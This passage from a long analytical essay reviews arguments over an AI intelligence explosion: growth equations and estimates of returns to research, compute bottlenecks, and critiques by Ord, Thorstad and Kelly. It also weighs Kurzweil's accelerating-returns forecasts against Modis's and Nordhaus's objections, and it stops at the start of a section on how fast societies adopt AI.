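The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that a machine that is more intelligent by some amount can design machines that are more intelligent by the same amount. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence doubles in just over seven generations and grows a thousandfold in 73. Shrinking improvements, as in the series that stops short of 100 points, would violate the thesis. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much one improvement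 contributes to the next.

### A model of growth

Yudkowsky called this contribution the return on cognitive reinvestment and sketched three possibilities. In an intelligence "fizzle", most problems get exponentially harder, so huge amounts of extra thought achieve very little. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, as earlier inventions did. In an explosion, an AI that can rewrite its own software and buy more hardware improves far faster than people ever have, because people could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. To support the explosion scenario, he argued that evolution did not need exponentially longer to produce each large gain in our ancestors' intelligence, although he admitted that this summary was very oversimplified.

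Economists had meanwhile developed an equation for a similar problem. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research adds to technology in general, and several researchers have since applied it to AI:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *R* is research effort, *c* is a constant and *A* is the level of software, measured by how much intellectual work AI can do on given hardware. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. With β = 0.5, once software is four times better, the same research effort yields half the growth rate.

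When people do the research, *R* does not depend directly on *A*. Suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of hardware. If software becomes four times as efficient, the same hardware can run four times as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. With both exponents at 0.5, the extra researchers double the growth rate, but the increased difficulty of finding new ideas halves it, so growth stays exponential at a steady rate. Researchers usually express the balance between these effects as a ratio, *r* = λ/β. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

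Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 4 months and β is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings increase *A* about a thousandfold.

| λ | *r* | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 40 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 56 months | 111 months |

The three cases are similar in the first year and then diverge. The slowest takes almost four times as long as the fastest to complete twenty doublings. But even the slowest is quick compared with progress under constant research effort, where the first thousandfold gain would take about 25 years if the first doubling took the same time. So progress can be very fast for a period even if *r* is below 1, though it can't accelerate.

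### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define *r* more practically as the number of times software doubles whenever the cumulative work on it doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from the record of human research, before any AI does the work alone.

Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's central estimate of *r* for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Most of these are above 1, but they measure research effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores how good the researchers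 are. The work on images also measured the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

A more serious problem is that researchers achieved all these gains while their computers were getting faster, so some of the ideas may have worked only because of the new machines. Allowing for this, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* on fixed hardware to between about 0.5 and 2. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and these too fall on both sides of 1. Such data don't establish whether *r* is above or below 1.

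Eth and Davidson also calculate how a fizzle would unfold. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. A company that has just trained a leading system can use the same computers to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so the first AI able to do all AI research might immediately supply far more labour than the human researchers it replaced. They add that it might not if each copy must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

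### Three feedback loops

AI could improve more than software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, which they expect to start in the order shown here. Each percentage is their estimate of the probability that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over that loop and any earlier ones.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
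|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and print a new stock | About 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Builds factories and chips, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 90% | A further 10⁵-fold |

The last loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to produce an explosion because doubling the number of robots doubles their output, even without new ideas. It would also be the slowest to start. An explosion confined to software could happen inside a few companies before outsiders had time to respond, while one that required new factories would be publicly visible and involve many countries.

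The room for growth is the distance to physical limits, measured in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. In recent years, each new generation of GPT has taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective computing power. If that relationship continued to hold, a gain of 10¹³ would amount to only about four steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues leave out regulation and conflict, so their overall odds of acceleration would be lower than those in the table.

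### How long each step takes

With *r* at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into five years, at which point the equation makes *A* infinite. Nobody in the field seems to expect this to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that real growth would probably depart from the curve before it hit any distant limit.

Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. Somebody has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next. He calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* is still finite on that date, however large the steps are.

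Ord states the exact conditions for infinite growth in finite time. Let *T*ₙ be the duration of the *n*th step and Δ*A*ₙ the improvement it brings. Then *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The sum of all the durations *T*ₙ is finite.
- The sum of all the improvements Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that AIs had taken over the work of doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast and need one year for the second, six months for the third, and half as long for each one after that. They would finish infinitely many doublings in four years. But if a factory needs at least three months to make the new chips for each doubling, the doublings stop getting faster once they reach that limit. Speed then grows at a steady exponential rate, doubling four times a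 year.

Meeting one condition, even by a wide margin, does not make up for failing the other. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum grows without limit, so even enormous improvements at each step never reach infinity in a finite time. If the *n*th step takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, the sum is finite, and improvements as small as 1/*n* are enough.

Yudkowsky's history of the first nuclear reactor shows how much generation time can affect the speed of growth, even when growth is far from infinite. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late, as other atoms broke down. If prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had produced the same 1.0006 on their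 own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Training is the obvious delay between generations of AI, but Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms could shorten it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of 10 to build a larger system. Prompting and other methods of improving a finished model take even less time. Ord accepts that some improvement loops take only seconds, but expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero.

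Ord therefore expects growth to go through several phases. It is exponential at first, while humans do the research. As AI takes over, the steps get shorter and growth speeds up. When the steps can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a faster rate, and it finally levels off as the technology nears some limit. This makes an intelligence explosion less extreme than the equation suggests, but it doesn't make it safe. Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

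### Research needs more than thought

The growth model with fixed hardware allows the number of AI researchers to grow but omits their need for computers to test their ideas. Because the number of computers is fixed, a shortage could stop the acceleration even if *r*, as estimated from the past, is well above 1. This is the most damaging objection to an explosion in software alone.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rebuilt the model with two inputs, intellectual labour and computing power for research. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In terms of the exponents used above, software growth explodes under these conditions:

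- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for computing power, and the condition is λ > β, the same as before.
- If σ equals 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research.
- If σ is below 1, computing power limits everything, and the condition is β < 0.

In the last case, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

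The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that the two inputs replace each other easily. The estimate was 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

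They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow as models do. This version considers the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest models, and the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

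The data do not show which of the two estimates is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it fixes in advance the number of large experiments each company could run. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

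Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could work around a shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And a large number of careful workers could choose better experiments, catch mistakes before the experiments ran, and stop them once the results were clear.

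In Whitfill and Wu's model, if researchers need experiments near the size of the best current model, better software reduces the compute needed for a test of a given size but also makes the models they must test larger, so they can run no more tests than before. A fixed ability to learn from small experiments multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, and then the bottleneck returns. To avoid it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and nobody has shown that they would or that they could not.

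Human labour may be a bottleneck too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of it among the things that could weaken the feedback, along with shortages of computing power to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, research goes only ten times as fast. Eth and Davidson reply that people would move to the tasks AI cannot do. Once AI handles 95% of tasks, the remaining 5% would get 20 times as much human effort as today.

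But that is still a one-time gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that the simple model combines. Some advances let a given computer do more AI research, and others shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If an AI cannot do a necessary task, running more copies of it won't help, so the second kind of progress has to continue until people are no longer needed.

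### Whether ideas become too hard to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He argues that such unusual growth needs very good evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom provides it. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process holds up the rest, physical resources run out, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

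The best-known evidence on the first point is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This makes Chalmers's proportionality thesis look doubtful, because chip designers needed ever more effort for the same proportional gain.

Yet the same history gives a high value of *r*. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled about every two years for roughly forty years, so output doubled about twenty times, or nearly five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues also cite a figure of about five for the computing power that a dollar buys. Ideas were becoming much harder to find, but if better chips had supplied the researchers, their number would have grown more than fast enough to compensate.

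This is a good answer to the claim that an explosion is impossible because new ideas get harder to find. It does not settle Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, because chip research also used laboratories, machines and factories that grew along with the number of researchers. Davidson and colleagues accept that counting only intellectual work would give a figure below five. A good record over forty years also does not show that the pattern would last through gains of many millions.

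The point about modest gains is harder to assess because it depends on how progress is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily on Elo, the usual rating scale for players, while computing power has grown exponentially. But Elo is logarithmic, as Ord explains, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither measure shows how much a better AI would contribute to AI research, which is what the growth model depends on.

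### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that it is a mistake to picture intelligence as rising, because there are many kinds of thinking and no single scale on which to rank them. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anybody at arithmetic. Designers always face trade-offs, he says, so no mind will be best at everything. He expects AI to produce many kinds of minds that differ from ours, none of which simply ranks above ours.

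He may be right about intelligence in general, but the growth model does not depend on it. *A* can stand more narrowly for the amount of AI research that a given computer can do, which could grow explosively even if squirrels remained better than AI at finding acorns. Ord grants that the usual equation describes an explosion of labour or efficiency more than of intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

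Kelly's objection then becomes a doubt about what the explosion would produce. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord says that even with unlimited computing power, it is unclear whether today's methods would produce systems that excel at tasks without such a check. An AI might become superb at improving AI but stay mediocre at diplomacy. It would then fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, though it could still be very powerful.

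Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above us, when humans might already be close to it. Nobody can rule this out, but a limit on how intelligent one mind can be would not limit how many minds a company could run, or how fast it could run them.

Kelly is more convincing about what follows an explosion. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how cells age, because researchers need experiments on living things, and those take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concedes much of this while predicting a century of technological progress in a decade. It expects the greatest speed-up in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development or particle physics. So AI research could explode without an equally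 sudden change in medicine, which would be compatible with the tool view's claim that society changes slowly.

### What would have to be measured

The mathematics gives the conditions for an explosion, but not the values of *r*, σ or the shortest possible generation time. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion will happen unless the shape of the whole curve is already known. Weak returns now could give way to strong ones later, or the reverse. Close to the threshold, a small error in an estimate can reverse the prediction, and current estimates of *r* have very large errors. Ord suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

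## Kurzweil's curves of technological progress

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts on history, whereas the models of an intelligence explosion work out what would happen if AI took over a research process. He plots how fast technologies have improved, finds that the curves are exponential, and extends them into the future. He used this method to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, dates he has kept since his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

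### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil described the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and argued for it at length in a 2001 essay of the same name. People use one generation of technology to build the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each improvement speeds up later ones. He thinks most forecasters miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

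Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the first decade of this century counts as 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of about 20,000 years over the century. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he admitted that this overall rate is harder to measure than the price of computing, and most of his argument rests on computing.

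A single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as engineers exhaust the method, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil accepts this, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the features on a chip would be only a few atoms wide. But he argues that another method takes over when one runs out, and that the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. In computing he counts five methods: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional chips. Four transitions in a century are decent evidence that there will be a fifth, but they don't guarantee that a successor will exist when engineers need one.

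Kurzweil compares such different machines on one chart by their price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys after inflation. STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), the transcript of a talk, explains that he uses this measure because people buy computation and storage, not transistors. The chart shows the best machines of their day rather than the average office computer.

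### Exponential and double-exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, derives such growth from two assumptions. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

- *V* = *c*₁*W*: computers improve in proportion to knowledge.
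- d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*: knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers.

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), and both quantities grow by a constant percentage each year. This is the borderline case in the economists' growth model, where *r* equals 1 and better tools exactly make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Kurzweil assumes this balance without explaining it.

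On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line. When Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on such a scale, the plot curved upwards. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. If the growth rate itself grows exponentially, growth is double-exponential. Over a century, doubling every three years multiplies a quantity by about ten billion, whereas the curve Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century rises by a factor of about 250 trillion.

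Kurzweil attributes the extra acceleration to increased spending. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, which adds to the knowledge of how to build them. If spending grows exponentially too, the growth rate of *W* rises along with it. But spending on computers can't keep outgrowing the economy indefinitely, because it would eventually take up all of it. The double exponential is therefore riskier to extrapolate than the plain one.

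### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gets dates from the curve by comparing computers with brains. He takes 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each, and 200 calculations per second for each connection, and multiplies them to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For all of humanity he multiplies this by ten billion people. In 2001 the curve gave these dates:

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
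|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

On The Technium, Kevin Kelly calls this a very crude comparison, and Kurzweil says that an intelligent machine needs the right software as well as enough hardware. He thought the best way to get that software was to scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its design, and he expected scanning to improve exponentially too. He predicted cheap hardware in the early 2020s and the software a few years later, so that machines would match people by 2029, but the price curve covers only the hardware part of that argument.

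In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly as many as all human brains together perform. If people spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, they would add a billion times that capacity each year, which he judged enough for a profound transformation.

The date of the singularity depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billion times as the threshold. With yearly doublings, a threshold of a million times would have put it ten years earlier. Nothing special happens to the curve in 2045, and Kurzweil does not say that it does. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole. Densities at the horizon are not infinite, but it is hard to see past the horizon from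 outside.

### How errors change the dates

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, but if computing improves exponentially, even a large error in the estimate moves Kurzweil's date relatively little. The economist William Nordhaus, for instance, puts the figure at about 10¹⁸ operations per second, 50 times Kurzweil's. A hundredfold difference is only about 6.6 doublings, so if price-performance doubles every 1.5 years, it moves the date by ten years. (Kurzweil put the delay at about six years, since he assumed faster doubling.) An error of ten thousand times would move it by only 20 years.

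The doubling time affects the date more. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second in 2000, 23 doublings short of his figure for a brain. $1,000 would buy that much computation by 2023 at one doubling a year, by about 2034 at one every 1.5 years, and by 2046 at one every two years. The date therefore depends heavily on whether the curve kept its pace after 2000.

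From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's chart also switches to counting a simpler kind of calculation, the kind a neural network needs, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary one. This is probably sensible for comparisons with a brain, but by his own estimate it brings the dates forward by about six years.

### The curve since 2005

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil extends the price-performance chart to 2023. In 2023, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, adjusted for inflation. This is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months.

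Exponential growth in computing continued, which is impressive because many people had expected it to run into physical limits. But the double exponential growth did not continue. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil said that price-performance was doubling about once a year, and on his theory the doublings should since have become faster. Even one doubling a year would have produced a roughly 260,000-fold gain, more than 20 times the actual gain. His claim in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity" is fair if the schedule means continued exponential growth, but computing has fallen several years behind the curve he published in 2001.

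Price-performance also measures only operations per dollar, not what AI can do with them. According to Nordhaus, the fastest supercomputer in 2016 ran at 93 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than four times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain, yet nobody knew how to program it to do a person's job. A company can also build a far more capable system in a year when computing gets no cheaper, by finding a better training method or buying ten times as many chips. The curve helps explain why large AI systems became affordable, but it can't show how close they are to human abilities.

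### When exponentials flatten

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has been Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left:

*X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15% once growth reaches 13% of its ceiling, and he thinks most people would notice the difference then. From that point, only about a sevenfold increase remains before the ceiling. For example, total oil production in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, but later clearly followed an S-curve.

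Modis then applies this to Kurzweil's claim that many technologies are approaching the "knee" of their curves, where they suddenly shoot up. He points out that an exponential has no knee, because the point where it seems to bend depends on the chart's scale. If the knee means the point when growth begins to affect society seriously, he puts it at 7 to 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for at most a 14-fold increase. But he gets these percentages from oil, transistors and population, and they may not apply to computing. If the knee was near 2005, as Kurzweil thought, the later 11,200-fold gain in price-performance far exceeds Modis's limit.

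Successive technologies don't remove the problem entirely. Modis argues that a series of small S-curves can itself form a larger one, as three waves of railway building did in Italy. Kurzweil answers that a limit exists but is far off. He says that rabbits in a new habitat run out of food, whereas each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next. His models predict that computing will not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, acknowledges that Kurzweil knows every exponential flattens eventually, but doesn't share his optimism. The disagreement is about how high the limit is, which nobody can determine from the early part of the curve.

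Modis has a better case when he examines particular trends. Kurzweil presented the growth of the US economy as exponential, and on a logarithmic chart it does look nearly straight. Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the data and found that the S-curve matched about three times better on a standard statistical measure. But his method can also produce wrong forecasts. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 he expected internet use in the United States to level off at about 72% of the population, and it has since passed 90%.

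A related complaint, made in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, is that Kurzweil leaves out the technologies that didn't follow his law. The review grants that his many charts are a wake-up call for people unused to exponential change. He has since narrowed the claim from "all of technology" in 2001 to information technologies in the 2024 book. The narrower version is much easier to defend, but it gives less reason to expect that food, housing or surgery will improve at the same speed.

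### The six epochs

Kurzweil does not stop at computers. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each built on the one before:

1. Atoms form and combine into chemical structures.
2. Life appears and stores information in DNA.
3. Animals evolve brains.
4. Humans develop technology.
5. Human intelligence merges with the technology that humans have made.
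6. Intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computation.

The singularity opens the fifth epoch. As evidence for the pattern, Kurzweil cites the shrinking time between major steps. The first cells took billions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web spread in a few years.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in a postscript on Kurzweil, asked whether such trends merely connect arbitrarily chosen steps. To answer this objection, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists of milestones from different sources and found the same acceleration in all of them. Modis had assembled that collection, and his description of it casts doubt on its reliability. One list came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology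 professor had posted on the internet. Only one dated list, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

Modis sorted the 302 entries into 28 clusters and extended the trend with an exponential and an S-curve. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then ever closer together until they arrived every six days in 2022. The S-curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that none of the first three milestones predicted by the exponential appeared. This counts against the exponential only if one accepts his judgement of what qualifies as a milestone, and someone else might well have counted smartphones or deep learning.

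Modis also raises the possibility that lists of milestones favour recent events because people remember them better, which would undermine his own forecast as much as Kurzweil's. When a friend told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, Modis wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years. If events seem less important as time passes, a list made in any century will show milestones becoming more frequent towards the present.

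Fisher and Severini object to how Kurzweil uses the epochs in his argument. Kurzweil calls the growth of order the "purpose" of technological change and the singularity our "destiny", which turns a regularity in past events into something that must continue. As an early example of the danger, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "law of acceleration" based on how quickly coal production doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought itself and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

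Kurzweil can reply that he offers a mechanism, since better computers help people design better computers. That is a reasonable defence of the price curve, but it works less well for the epochs. Stars, natural selection and chip companies operate in very different ways, and a common pattern in their dates is weak evidence of a common law. The forecast for 2029 does not depend on the epochs, though, and someone could discard everything before 1900 and still take the trend in computing seriously.

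### Allen and Greaves on the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the weaker half of the forecast, which concerns software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get that software people must either understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience would have to speed up massively. They expected a "complexity brake" instead, in which scientists find more to explain the further they look into a natural system, and so progress more slowly.

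Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they supposed. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes. He thought these would compress to about 50 million and that perhaps half of those describe the brain, which is no more than a large computer program contains. The brain has trillions of connections, so its structure must repeat a limited number of patterns many times, and scientists need to understand only those patterns.

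The genome's small size is a good reply to the idea that every circuit in the brain needs its own explanation. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to interpret. A genome works only inside a cell that can read it, and the brain then learns from its surroundings for years. The genome's size does not show how long scientists will need to work this out.

The dispute now matters less for the forecast, because the developers of large language models trained artificial neural networks on text instead of reverse-engineering the brain or waiting for neuroscience. Their approach is closest to creating something from scratch. Kurzweil had mentioned trained networks in 2001, but he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". So Allen and Greaves may be right about neuroscience even if human-level AI arrives well before 2045. If it arrives by 2029, it will probably not be by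 the route Kurzweil relied on.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

If technology is accelerating as broadly as Kurzweil says, the acceleration should eventually appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for it in US data. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

Cheap computing is not enough to produce such growth, because people also need physical goods such as food, and production needs energy, labour and materials. As in Whitfill and Wu's model of AI research, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, in this case between information and everything else. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates because producers rely increasingly on the input that improves fastest. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs hold production back.

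Nordhaus first examined consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of people's budgets, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on production.

| Question | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
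| Is capital's share of income rising? | By about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but with a singularity around 2100 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The overall ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes, though it is far from dominant | Positive, but with a singularity over a century away |
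| Do bad measurements hide a surge? | No broad surge in industries that use information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus uses the last test to respond to a common argument from optimists, that statistics miss the value of phones, apps and other digital goods. He accepts that they miss some of it. But if computers were making other industries much more productive, those industries should have shown rapid gains, and most did not. He published the final version of the paper in 2021. One reader in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted two of its seven tests as pointing to a singularity, both more than 100 years away.

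These results are a serious problem for the claim that overall progress doubles in speed every decade. If it did, productivity growth should have risen sharply between the 1950s and 2014, but it fell. The results are much weaker evidence about the future, because the data in the 2017 version end before today's language models existed, and a long period without rapid growth does not rule out a later take-off. In Nordhaus's simulation, with information capital improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth stays unremarkable for decades and then soars after about 70 years.

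### Steady acceleration and an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil and believers in an intelligence explosion both think technology helps improve technology, but they describe different feedback loops. Kurzweil's runs through the whole economy. Engineers, companies and customers have kept it going for more than a century, and it doesn't need intelligent machines. An intelligence explosion would happen within AI research, begin only when AI could do most of that work, and perhaps take months.

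A smooth historical curve is therefore poor evidence for an explosion. Human researchers produced every point on it, and Bloom's figures for chips show that sustaining progress took more and more of them. If people keep adding researchers and money, Kurzweil's curve could continue even if *r* is below 1 and AI left to improve itself would slow down. Conversely, even if computing stopped getting cheaper, better software might still set off an explosion on the chips that companies already own.

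Kurzweil expects the two processes to meet. In 2001 he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. For them, a year would be like a millennium, and they would use their discoveries to become more intelligent still. This sounds much like Good's intelligence explosion, except that the scientists are enhanced people. Kurzweil's merger therefore depends on the acceleration being steady enough for people to keep up. Brain links and nanorobots have to go through laboratories, clinical trials and operating theatres, and if AI improved a thousandfold during a single trial, the merger would come too late.

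## How fast societies take up new technology

Kurzweil's curves and the models of an intelligence explosion describe how fast technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor base the strongest current form of the tool view on how fast people adopt it. They forecast that widespread adoption of AI will take decades. Unlike most claims about AI's future, this forecast can be compared with a long historical record and current statistics.

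### Four stages and their speed limits

Scholars who study how technologies spread distinguish between invention, innovation (turning an invention into products) and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor applied this scheme to AI in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also divide diffusion into early adoption, when people try a product out, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit it. Slides that Narayanan based on the essay give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

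| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are not yet reliable products |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

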